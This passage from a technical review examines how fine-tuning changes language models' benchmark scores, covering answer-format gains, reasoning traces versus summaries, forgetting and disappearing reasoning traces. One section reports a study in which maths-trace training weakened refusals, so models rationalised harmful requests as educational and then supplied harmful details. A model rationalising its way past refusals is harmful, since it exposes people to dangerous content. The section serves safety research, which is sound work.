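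Lenient answer extraction takes even less work, because it reuses existing responses. The scoring program accepts an answer in any reasonable form, and researchers compare the gain from fine-tuning under the strict and lenient rules. They have to apply the same rules to the model before and after fine-tuning. They should also report the share of readable answers next to the accuracy, as *Intention Collapse* (2026) does for multiple-choice tests. A rule that accepts the last number in a response will sometimes give credit for a number that isn't the model's answer.

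Sampling many responses to each question compensates for occasional format failures as well as occasional mistakes. If a model gives a readable answer 60 percent of the time, it will almost certainly give at least one readable answer in 16 tries. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), SFT raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME'24 from 72.9 to 77.3 percent on one try. With many tries, the models all reached 93.3 percent, or 28 of the 30 problems. SFT apparently made correct solutions more frequent without enabling the model to solve new problems, though a difference could have appeared on only the two remaining problems.

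Other experiments that sampled many answers per problem have had different results. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models of up to 680 million parameters on game puzzles that require a sequence of moves. SFT on the moves alone raised single-try accuracy at every size, but in the larger models it added less to the share of puzzles solved within 16 tries. SFT on reasoning traces gave the highest 16-try scores, especially on harder puzzles. Yu and colleagues also cite studies in which SFT increased the number of problems a model could solve at all. Answer-only training may therefore be closer to pure elicitation than training on traces is.

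Researchers can also train a copy of the model on examples that have the required format but irrelevant or meaningless content, then subtract its gain from the gain from real training. Yang and colleagues' garbled examples come close to this. Training on them raised the score by 13.9 points, compared with 26.3 for the real training, so 12.4 points of the gain depended on intelligible solutions.

### Giving every model the same practice

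Comparisons between published models need a different control, because the models have had different practice with the test format. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave every model some practice before testing it. They trained each model with reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer. Then they trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answer key, rewarding each response that agreed with the majority of the model's own responses.

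Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had reported scores averaging 27 points above the base model's, but the gap almost vanished after the practice. An untuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a reported score of 0.6 percent on MATH500, compared with 50.0 percent for its fine-tuned version. After practice, the untuned model scored 40.5 percent and the fine-tuned version 46.3 percent, so the original 0.6 percent was a poor measure of the untuned model's mathematical ability.

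One kind of fine-tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead. These models were trained on responses from a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel take their lead as a sign that such training can improve reasoning itself.

The method may overstate how much of the gain comes from learning the answer format, because the practice is itself substantial training. Its second stage is 300 steps on the test questions, which helped more on MATH500 than the single labelled example did. Some of the base model's improvement could therefore be better reasoning. Models did almost as well on a half of MATH500 that they hadn't practised on, so memorising the test questions doesn't explain the improvement. The results show that the base models could catch up without worked solutions or many labelled answers, but not that they were equally good at reasoning from the start.

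### When a format gain is still useful

A format gain is useful to developers who need answers that other software can read, even if the model reasons no better. It can also correct a score that underestimates what a model can do, as it did for two models on a test of diagnosis from hospital records. Wang and Heckel's practice raised the small model Gemma-3-1B from 21.9 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, to 42.3 percent. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4 to 86 percent.

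A better prompt, or a program that accepts more answer formats, can sometimes raise the score as much as fine-tuning and may take less effort. In the linguistics challenge, the three best teams asked for answers only and put their effort into programs that extracted them. A gain from fine-tuning may also disappear when the required format changes, as it did between the two halves of Test of Time.

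Making answers readable can also do harm. In the invented example at the start, the untuned model gave 24 right answers, 36 wrong ones and 40 unreadable ones for every 100 questions. After fine-tuning, it gave 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones. This is an improvement if a wrong answer does no more harm than an unreadable one. But in a hospital or a bank, an unreadable answer would prompt someone to check, and a wrong answer in the correct format might be used without a check.

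## What written-out reasoning adds

The ten-example experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggest that worked solutions can raise a model's score just by getting it to write out its steps. Worked solutions might also teach the model the steps themselves. To test this, researchers need training sets with the same questions but different amounts of the reasoning.

### What a trace contains that an answer lacks

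Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 7 and 8 and the target is 29, the answer is 7 × 3 + 8. A trace might read: "8 × 3 = 24, and 24 + 7 = 31, which is too high. Try 7 × 3 = 21. Then 21 + 8 = 29."

There are up to 108 ways to combine three numbers. The player can start with any of three pairs and combine it in six ways (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), then combine the result with the remaining number in six ways again. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so one that answers immediately can do very little computation to search through these possibilities. A model that writes out its reasoning can do one small calculation at a time and read each result back from its own text.

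The answer also fits more than one method. "Multiply the two smaller numbers and add the largest" gives 29 here, but with the numbers 2, 5 and 9 and a target of 43, it gives 19, and the solution is 9 × 5 − 2. The trace follows a procedure that works for any numbers, trying combinations and comparing each result with the target until one matches. Training on the words "too high" and "Try" makes the model more likely to try another combination after a miss.

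However, the same training makes the model more likely to begin with 8 × 3, which did not lead to a solution. The model could also learn to write "too high" and "Try" at plausible moments without comparing anything.

### Maths problems with and without traces

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested whether traces for maths problems improve reasoning in other subjects. They had Qwen3-32B solve 20,480 maths problems and kept one correct response to each. Every response had a long exploratory trace, with false starts and checks, followed by a tidy summary that set out the solution step by step. The researchers fine-tuned base models on four datasets of about the same size:

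- **Full traces:** the complete responses.
- **Summaries only:** the same responses without the exploratory part.
- **Human solutions:** solutions to the same problems by people, mostly short and of mixed quality, with some steps missing.
- **Countdown traces:** complete responses by Qwen3-32B to Countdown puzzles instead of maths problems.

The summaries still contain worked solutions, so none of these datasets amounts to answer-only training. Each model made eight passes over its data, in 640 steps. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

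| Training data | MATH500 | AIME'24 | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Full traces | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Summaries only | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Countdown traces | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Human solutions | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

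Full traces raised the science score by 19 points, even though the training data contained only maths. (The paper's detailed tables put the base model's science score at 41.8 percent, which would make the gain 21.5 points.) Summaries added only 4 points, which could be due to chance, because GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions and the standard error of a score near 50 percent is about 3.6 points. The 15-point gap between full traces and summaries is much too large to be due to chance. Over three training seeds, the science score after training on full traces had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

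Training on Countdown, an arithmetic game with three or four numbers, improved scores in competition maths, programming and science. It helped maths more than training on summaries of real maths solutions did. Ren and colleagues conclude that procedures such as backtracking and checking can transfer even when the subject matter differs. In support of this, training on reasoning traces for programming problems raised Qwen3-14B's scores to 60.3 percent on AIME'24 and 62.5 percent in science. But Countdown training slightly lowered the instruction-following score.

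Some of the advantage of full traces comes from longer responses at test time. On the science questions, the model trained on full traces wrote about 9,000 tokens per response, while the one trained on summaries wrote 1,700. A fairer comparison would let both models use about the same number of tokens, for example by having the model trained on summaries answer five times and taking its most common answer. Length can't explain all of the advantage, though, because the model trained on full traces wrote even longer responses early in training and did worse.

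Ren and colleagues attribute the poor results from human solutions to low quality. But the summaries also differ in style, and a Qwen3 model wrote them, so they may have been easier for Qwen3 students to learn from. This can't be the only reason, because InternLM2.5-20B, from a different model family, also scored much higher on MATH500 with summaries (57.9 percent) than with human solutions (45.7 percent). Whatever the cause, a researcher who used only the human solutions would have concluded that fine-tuning on maths doesn't transfer and cuts programming ability almost in half.

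### Smaller and weaker models

The researchers repeated the comparison with other base models, with mixed results.

| Base model | MATH500: untuned | Full traces | Summaries only | GPQA-Diamond: untuned | Full traces | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 14.3% | 9.4% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8% | 86.2% | 74.3% | 14.6% | 37.9% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8% | 90.1% | 77.4% | 39.7% | 48.5% | 45.1% |
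| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 95.1% | 82.4% | 44.1% | 63.3% | 48.3% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 53.7% | 80.3% | 57.9% | 20.9% | 41.4% | 35.7% |

In maths, every model except the smallest scored 12 to 22 points higher with full traces than with summaries. In science, only Qwen3-14B scored much higher with full traces. For Qwen3-8B, the difference in science was 3 points, and its programming score was slightly lower with full traces.

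Parameter count alone doesn't explain the pattern. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but started with much lower maths scores. After training on Countdown traces, it gained less than a point on MATH500, while Qwen3-14B gained almost 14. Ren and colleagues suggest that Countdown provides a way to search for a solution but almost no mathematical knowledge, so a model must already have that knowledge.

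Training on full traces made Qwen3-1.7B worse at both maths and science. Its responses to AIME'24 problems averaged about 30,000 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768. In one response, it found the right candidates early but then repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it reached the limit. Ren and colleagues believe that weak models copy the length of the traces without learning the reasoning in them.

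To find where the trained 1.7B and 14B models differed, researchers measured how well each predicted 11 of the longest training responses. The larger model gave a higher probability to 89 percent of the tokens. It had a large advantage on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a conclusion or a change of direction. This fits the idea that the small model learned to calculate but not when to reconsider. The evidence is thin, since there were only 11 responses and any better model would probably have its largest advantage where the next word is hard to guess.

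### How much could the base models already do?

Part of the gain over an untuned base model does not come from better reasoning. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. Three of the five base models scored below that, which suggests that many of their responses had no readable answer. Qwen3-4B, for example, wrote an average of 12,700 tokens per science question before training and 2,300 after training on summaries. Its science score rose by almost 24 points, and training on full traces did no better. The traces therefore don't explain that gain, although they would have looked very effective if compared only with the untuned model.

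Comparing full traces with summaries is more informative, because both datasets show the model how to finish a response and box its answer. On AIME'24, where a lucky guess is very unlikely, training on full traces beat training on summaries by 49 points for Qwen3-14B, 34 for Qwen3-8B and 19 for Qwen3-4B, differences that learning the answer format can't explain.

These gains could still reflect better access to existing skills. Countdown traces contain no physics or chemistry, so a model that scores higher on science after training on them must be making better use of knowledge it already had. The maths gains may also come from existing skills, since the untuned Qwen3-14B already solved 78 percent of MATH500. Ren and colleagues don't report how many AIME'24 problems the base model could solve at least once in many tries, so it isn't possible to tell how often training enabled the model to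 solve problems it couldn't solve at all before.

If a model learns to check its work and abandon bad approaches, and does so in subjects absent from its training data, its reasoning has improved in a useful and fairly general way, even if it sometimes checked its work before. But the improvement can't extend to problems that require knowledge the model lacks, which may help explain why, in science, full traces had a large advantage over summaries only for Qwen3-14B.

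### Medical answers against medical reasoning

In *X-REASONER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested answer-only training directly. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts text and images, on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. One version trained on the answers alone, and the other trained on reasoning traces from a larger model, QwQ-32B, after the researchers had filtered them for correctness. They then evaluated both on new MedQA questions and on the health questions in MMLU-Pro, a separate exam.

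| Test | Untuned, direct answer | Trained on answers | Untuned, with reasoning | Trained on traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 49.3% | 57.6% | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| MMLU-Pro health questions | 43.7% | 47.2% | 47.8% | 54.2% |

Training on answers alone raised the score on the second exam by 3.5 points, so some of the improvement transferred. Training on traces raised it by 6.4 points. The model was already instruction-tuned, so these gains are less likely to have come from simply learning to respond to questions. Before fine-tuning, writing out its reasoning improved the model's MedQA score by only about 1 point, so training on traces seems to have made the written reasoning much more useful.

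The result depended on forcing the model to stop reasoning. About 17 percent of the responses from the model trained on traces never ended, often because it kept rechecking its work. When a response reached a set length, Liu and colleagues inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model then gave its answer. Without this step, the model scored 56.0 percent on MedQA, slightly below the model trained on answers alone. On the health questions it scored 49.0 percent, 1.2 points above the untuned model. The small Qwen3 models that Ren and colleagues tested might also have done better with a forced stop, so their low scores may understate how much they had learned.

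Both exams ask multiple-choice medical questions, so success on the second is fairly modest transfer. For a broader test, Liu and colleagues trained the model on 114,000 maths, programming and science questions. Training with traces raised its MedQA score by 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 for answers alone. On MMMU-Pro, which combines text with images, the gains were 2.1 and 1.4 points. Training with traces gave larger gains on every test, but the differences are small, and the researchers give no error bars.

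### The dip and recovery during training

Whether researchers find any transfer can depend on when they stop training. Ren and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B repeatedly as it trained on full traces. The figures below are averages over three seeds.

| Steps | Passes over the data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA-Diamond response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
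| 20 | ¼ | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 40 | ½ | 88.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 80 | 1 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 160 | 2 | 93.4% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 320 | 4 | 94.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 640 | 8 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

Every score in the table fell sharply by step 20. Maths recovered almost immediately, but the science score took about one pass to get clearly above its starting level, and instruction following took about four. A researcher who stopped after one pass would have seen a large gain in maths, small gains in programming and science, and worse instruction following. With a learning rate one fifth as high, the results after one pass looked even worse, with the science score exactly where it had started and instruction following down from 64 to 41 percent. Earlier studies had reported weak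 transfer after similarly short training.

Response length helps explain the dip. By step 20, the average science response had grown from 1,000 tokens to more than 23,000, so many responses probably reached the limit before giving an answer. As in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the model learned to write long responses before it learned to use the extra length well. On one geometry problem, the model at step 40 derived an equation it couldn't solve, returned to it repeatedly and ran out of tokens. At step 640, it made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, but caught it by solving the problem a second way and corrected it.

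Phrases that signal backtracking, such as "wait" and "let me recheck", show a similar pattern. In correct science responses, they rose from 0.4 per thousand tokens in the base model to 14.7 at step 40, then fell to 9.2 by step 640 while accuracy kept improving. More backtracking was therefore not always better, and the later model apparently backtracked more selectively.

The dip also appeared when the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, when they trained on programming problems and when they kept the learning rate constant. Granite-4.1-8B, from another developer, fell from 74.5 to 20.1 percent on MATH500 before rising to 92.9 percent. Gemma3-27B ended with large gains, but its scores changed more erratically during training.

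However, scores that dip don't always recover fully. With human solutions, Qwen3-14B's programming score fell from 37.5 to 6.5 percent and recovered only to 20.4. Training can also go on too long. When the researchers doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and made 16 passes, the science score peaked at 58 percent after about four passes and ended at 50, while the AIME'24 score fell from 57 to 37 percent. Other groups have reported an early peak followed by a decline under different conditions. Ren and colleagues suggest using response length as a rough guide. In their main runs, responses got shorter as scores improved, and in the overtrained run, they began to get longer again as scores fell.

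### Eight passes over a few examples

Ren and colleagues tried to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of extra steps by comparing eight passes over about 2,500 examples with one pass over about 20,000. Both runs took 640 steps with 32 examples per step.

| Training | AIME'24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 examples, one pass | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
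| 2,500 examples, eight passes | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 examples, eight passes | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

Repeating the smaller set gave better scores on all four tests, with a 13-point advantage in science. This agrees with the results of Kopiczko and colleagues and extends them to programming and instruction following. Evidently, a model can't learn everything in a long trace from one training pass.

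Eight passes over the larger set worked best, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that variety still helps. That run also took 640 steps, but it used 256 examples per step, so the model processed eight times as much text as in either of the other runs. The additional 3 to 6 points could come from variety, the extra computation or the larger batches.

### Correct traces from different teachers

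A trace can reach the right answer and still be a poor training example. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), Li, Xi and colleagues compared traces from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, for the same set of about 500,000 maths problems. They kept only traces with correct answers, fine-tuned four base models on each teacher's traces, and averaged the scores over five maths tests.

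| Base model | DeepSeek-R1 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Models trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces fitted their training data more closely than models trained on gpt-oss-120b traces, but did worse on new problems. Their training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 per token, compared with around 0.6 for the gpt-oss-120b traces. Neither longer training nor allowing responses three times as long closed the gap on new problems.

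The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a trace are easy to predict. Suppose (the figures are invented) that routine tokens have a loss of 0.05 and tokens where the reasoning takes a new turn have a loss of 1.8. If 10 percent of the tokens are turns, the average loss is 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.23. If 30 percent are turns, it is about 0.58, even though the model predicts turns equally well in both cases. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. After training, the loss on a sample of important reasoning words was 1.5 for DeepSeek-R1 traces and 1.8 for gpt-oss-120b traces. The overall losses differed much more in relative terms because the DeepSeek-R1 traces contained more routine text.

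The researchers then used another language model to label each step in the traces. In the DeepSeek-R1 traces, 33 percent of steps proposed a new approach and 62 percent developed the current one, compared with 23 and 75 percent in the gpt-oss-120b traces. DeepSeek-R1 was also more likely to follow one new idea immediately with another, and a student trained on its traces did the same. Deleting a random tenth of the steps made little difference to the effectiveness of the DeepSeek-R1 data but noticeably reduced that of the gpt-oss-120b data, which suggests that more of the DeepSeek-R1 steps were unnecessary.

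To test whether branching was the cause, Li and colleagues ranked the DeepSeek-R1 traces by how many of their steps contained words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the fewest such steps raised its average score from 57.4 to 59.6 percent, while training it on the other half gave 56.2 percent. Length was not the problem, because removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5 percent.

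This is good evidence that excessive branching does some harm, but it recovered only about two fifths of the gap between the teachers for Qwen3-8B. The rest must have other causes, such as clearer explanations or a better choice of method. All five tests were in maths, so the experiment shows which traces help with new maths problems but not which transfer best to other subjects.

This result is compatible with the benefits of backtracking in the Countdown experiment if a model needs some examples of changing course but does worse when the changes come before any idea has been pursued far enough. Ren and colleagues also found that the choice of teacher mattered. Qwen3-14B scored 57.9 percent in science with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 63.3 percent with traces from Qwen3-32B.

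### From the Tower of Hanoi to shortest paths

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, or 31 for five disks and 127 for seven. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) noticed that models often abandon such puzzles on the grounds that the solution would be too long, even when they have plenty of tokens left. They call this "context anxiety".

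They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on correct traces that didn't mention running out of space, and left the final answers out of the loss so that the model trained only on the reasoning. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks, from 2 to 12, and the test puzzles had 3, 5 or 7. They also tested the model on finding the shortest path through a grid, a task absent from the training data. As a control, they trained another copy on correct traces without removing the ones that mentioned running out of space.

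| Test | Untuned | Filtered traces | All correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest path, 5 × 5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Shortest path, 7 × 7 grid | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest path, 9 × 9 grid | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The gains on the Tower of Hanoi are too small to show much. The percentages correspond to 30 problems per level, so the improvement is two problems at five disks and one at seven. The test sizes also fall between the training sizes, so success would not have shown that the model could handle longer solutions than those in its training data.

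The result for 5 × 5 grids is stronger. The model solved nine of 30 problems after training, up from one, and chance in the sample of problems would produce a difference that large only about 1 percent of the time. But the control model solved seven of the same problems after getting much worse at the Tower of Hanoi, so the gain on grids probably didn't come from getting better at Hanoi. Both models may instead have learned to continue through a long solution or to finish their responses properly.

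On puzzles with seven disks, the filter reduced the rate at which judges detected these worries about length from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy hardly changed. The model seriously attempted the puzzles more often, but nearly all of its attempts were still wrong. More persistence evidently helps only when the model is already close to being able to solve the problem.

### The effect on refusals

Persistence can also do harm. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests from a safety benchmark called HEx-PHI and had GPT-4.1 rate the responses. They counted an attack as successful if a response got the worst possible rating.

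| Qwen3-14B | Successful attacks | Responses that rationalise the request |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Summaries only | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Full traces | 53.7% | 67.3% |

Although the training data was all maths, training on full reasoning traces more than doubled the success rate of attacks. Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B also became substantially less safe. Training on summaries of the same solutions reduced safety much less, so the maths itself was not the cause.

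The untuned models often refused harmful requests in a sentence or two. After training on full traces, a model would typically begin with a warning, reason that the request might be for educational purposes, and then provide the harmful details with some caveats. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is a form of transfer, because the traces train a model to keep looking for ways past obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse harmful requests.

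Another possible explanation is that the untuned model complied with some harmful requests but answered too badly to get the worst rating, in which case better answers would look like weaker safety. This probably accounts for little of the increase, because training on summaries improved ordinary answers even more than training on full traces did, yet made attacks succeed only slightly more often.

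The evidence about rationalising is weaker. The researchers detected it by counting phrases in the model's reasoning, and a longer response has more chances to contain them. The rate of rationalising rose and fell with the success of attacks during training on full traces (correlation 0.98), but that doesn't show that the rationalising caused the harmful answers. The researchers also used base models, which lack the safety training that developers normally add before release, so the figures don't show how much protection a finished assistant would lose.

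## What fine-tuning takes away

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things the training data didn't cover. For example, training on Ren and colleagues' maths traces weakened refusals of harmful requests. Researchers call such losses forgetting, but a lower score can have three different causes and doesn't necessarily mean that training has erased something.

| Loss | What changes | How to detect it |
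|---|---|---|
| Weakened ability | The model reasons but makes more mistakes | The score stays low with other prompts and after brief retraining |
| Unused ability | The model could still solve the problem, but goes about it in a worse way | Another prompt, a few solved examples or brief unrelated training restores the score |
| Dropped habit of reasoning | The model answers at once, because the training answers contained no reasoning | Few responses contain a reasoning trace, and starting the trace for the model restores the score |

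Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems before fine-tuning and 50 afterwards. It now writes a reasoning trace for only 40 problems and solves 36 of them, still 90 percent. It solves 14 of the other 60. The model seems to have lost only the habit of writing traces, but the 40 problems may be the easy ones, so the researchers should also make it reason about the other 60. If the total rises only to 70, the missing traces explain half of the loss, and the researchers still have to find out whether the other half comes from an ability the model isn't using or one that has weakened.

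### A 2024 study of answer-only training

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether fine-tuning weakened Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They fine-tuned each model separately on MedQA, CosmosQA (a set of commonsense reading questions) and GSM8K, then tested the results on all three datasets and on a second set of medical exam questions. The training responses were bare answers, except on GSM8K, where the researchers used worked solutions because bare answers had not raised accuracy.

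When the fine-tuned models reasoned step by step, all three did worse on GSM8K than the original versions. The losses were generally largest for Llama, the smallest model. When the models answered directly, the GPT models improved on most of the datasets, but Llama lost accuracy on GSM8K after training on CosmosQA or MedQA. In one response about a painful eye, the fine-tuned Llama model repeated in step after step that the condition was serious and needed immediate attention, but never considered a diagnosis.

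Lobo and colleagues also cut reasoning traces short and asked for an answer. After training on MedQA or CosmosQA, Llama more often gave the same answer as with the full trace, so the later steps seemed to matter less. But if those steps only repeat the earlier ones, removing them would make no difference, and this test may have detected the same failure again. The researchers didn't try to restore the lost accuracy, so their results can't show whether training damaged Llama's reasoning or only changed how it responded.

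### Reasoning traces that disappear

Current reasoning models write a reasoning trace in a marked block before the final answer. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, researchers fine-tuned four such models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each training response explained the answer but had no separate trace. The researchers tested the models every 100 training steps on 256 questions from each of chemistry, GSM8K and programming. They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, non-empty and separate from the answer, even if its reasoning was wrong.

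The table shows results before training and after 2,000 steps, using each model's default way of formatting responses without a trace.

| Model | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry valid traces | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9% → 54.1% | 73.0% → 0.0% | 95.3% → 79.5% | 98.4% → 60.2% |
| Nemotron-7B | 34.0% → 53.5% | 73.0% → 0.0% | 94.5% → 92.4% | 100.0% → 99.4% |
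| Llama-R1-8B | 32.4% → 54.5% | 57.4% → 0.2% | 85.9% → 69.9% | 93.8% → 58.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23.8% → 19.9% | 83.6% → 59.2% | 96.5% → 41.4% | 99.6% → 44.9% |

By step 700, Qwen3-8B no longer produced any valid traces in chemistry, yet its chemistry accuracy nearly doubled over the whole run. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Part of the gain came from finishing more responses. Before training, 27 percent of the model's chemistry responses had an incomplete trace and earned no credit, and 39.6 percent of the rest were correct. Finishing every response could therefore account for about 11 of the 25 points gained.

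On GSM8K, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was still right 98 percent of the time when it produced a valid trace. The researchers take this to mean that the model reasons as well as before but less often. Their detailed figures suggest a narrower explanation. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from the 18 percent of responses that began a trace and never completed it. Another 22 percent or so had an empty trace, and the totals imply that more than 90 percent of those were correct. Skipping the trace did little harm on these school problems, perhaps because the model had learned to show its working in the answer instead.

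The results also depended on whether the training data represented the missing trace with an empty reasoning block or left the block out. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B kept 60 percent of its valid traces with the empty block and 96 percent without it, while Olmo-3-7B kept 80 percent with it and 45 percent without it. Llama-R1-8B kept a valid trace on every GSM8K problem with the empty block, but its accuracy still fell from 86 to 70 percent, so a failure to produce traces can't explain that loss.

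Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether losing the trace lowers accuracy. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), SFT without traces lowered a reasoning model's accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 percent and made its responses much shorter. Training on the model's own responses avoided this. *GRADE* (2026), which evaluates AI tutors, reports that one score fell from 0.72 to 0.22 when a model fine-tuned with LoRA ran in its reasoning mode. The model left its reasoning block empty and wrote free-form maths solutions instead of the required labels.

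### Leaving the empty trace out of the loss

If a training response contains an empty reasoning block, the loss includes the tokens that open and close the block. The model can lower its loss by closing the block immediately, and training strengthens that behaviour. Masking leaves those tokens out of the sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{t \notin E} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

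Here $E$ is the set of positions in the empty block. The model still learns to produce the answer, but the loss no longer rewards it for leaving the trace empty. Masking needs no new data. The researchers compared it with a more expensive remedy, in which GPT-5-mini wrote short traces for about 90 percent of the training questions. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry valid traces | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K valid traces |
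|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 73.0% | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| Standard | 54.1% | 0.0% | 79.5% | 60.2% |
| Masked | 42.8% | 81.4% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| With added traces | 50.8% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Masking prevented any drop in the GSM8K score, but the model scored 11 points lower in chemistry than it did with standard training. Most of that gap came from the 18 percent of chemistry responses in which the masked model didn't finish its reasoning trace. When it did finish, it scored 52.5 percent, about the same as the model that wrote no traces, so reasoning in a separate block seems to have added little on these questions.

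The remedies worked less well for other models. With masking, Llama-R1-8B wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K problem but scored 72 percent, 14 points below its original accuracy. Olmo-3-7B wrote valid traces for 69 percent of GSM8K problems with masking and 22 percent with the added traces. It usually stopped partway through a trace, long before the length limit.

### Reasoning in another model's style

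Training on complete responses can also lower reasoning scores if another model wrote them. In experiments from 2026, researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' replies to general chat questions. They tested the models on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. Scores for following instructions and for multiple-choice knowledge questions mostly held up, but some models got much worse at MATH500 and olympiad problems, with larger losses on harder problems. Removing the few maths questions from the chat data made no difference.

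The researchers considered several explanations for the drop in performance. The models might have been copying a weaker teacher, but Qwen models also got worse after training on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger. Training on text to which a model assigns low probability might disrupt it, but another model's lists of three-digit numbers did much less harm than the chat replies, even though the model assigned the lists lower probability. Training might also have added noise to the parameters, which should lower performance everywhere. To test this, the researchers trained models on a mixture of two kinds of data, each with its own label in the prompt. Performance fell only under one label, so the models had kept their ability and still used it under the other.

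They favour the explanation that the training makes a model reason in an unfamiliar style. Qwen models normally lay out maths with headings and mathematical notation, but stopped doing so after training on replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Starting a response with text from the original Qwen model helped the fine-tuned one recover, but the same text helped Llama models much less. A little training on chat replies the model had written before the fine-tuning usually restored its maths scores, even though those replies were unrelated to the tests.

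The recovery is strong evidence that most of the ability was still there. It is weaker evidence about style, because training on a model's own replies also restores its usual response length and its tendency to work in steps. Unusual wording alone doesn't seem to cause the loss, since models trained on their own replies in the voice of a pirate lost little or nothing in maths. However, allowing up to 64 attempts per olympiad problem narrowed the gap between one fine-tuned model and its original version without closing it, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model recovered only partly after full fine-tuning.

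### A loss that looked permanent

Researchers can mistake an ability that a model isn't using for one that has weakened, even when they test for the difference. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to maths problems. The first was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second on 4,480 solutions once each, in the same number of steps. The third was trained on the same problems as the first, just as often, but with a different solution each time. Sheikh then trained all three further on material that didn't teach maths, and tested them on 221 problems from MATH500.

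| First stage of training | Score after first stage | After one pass over everyday instructions | After 20 harsher steps on instructions | After 20 harsher steps on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated solutions | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Many solutions, seen once | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Repeated problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

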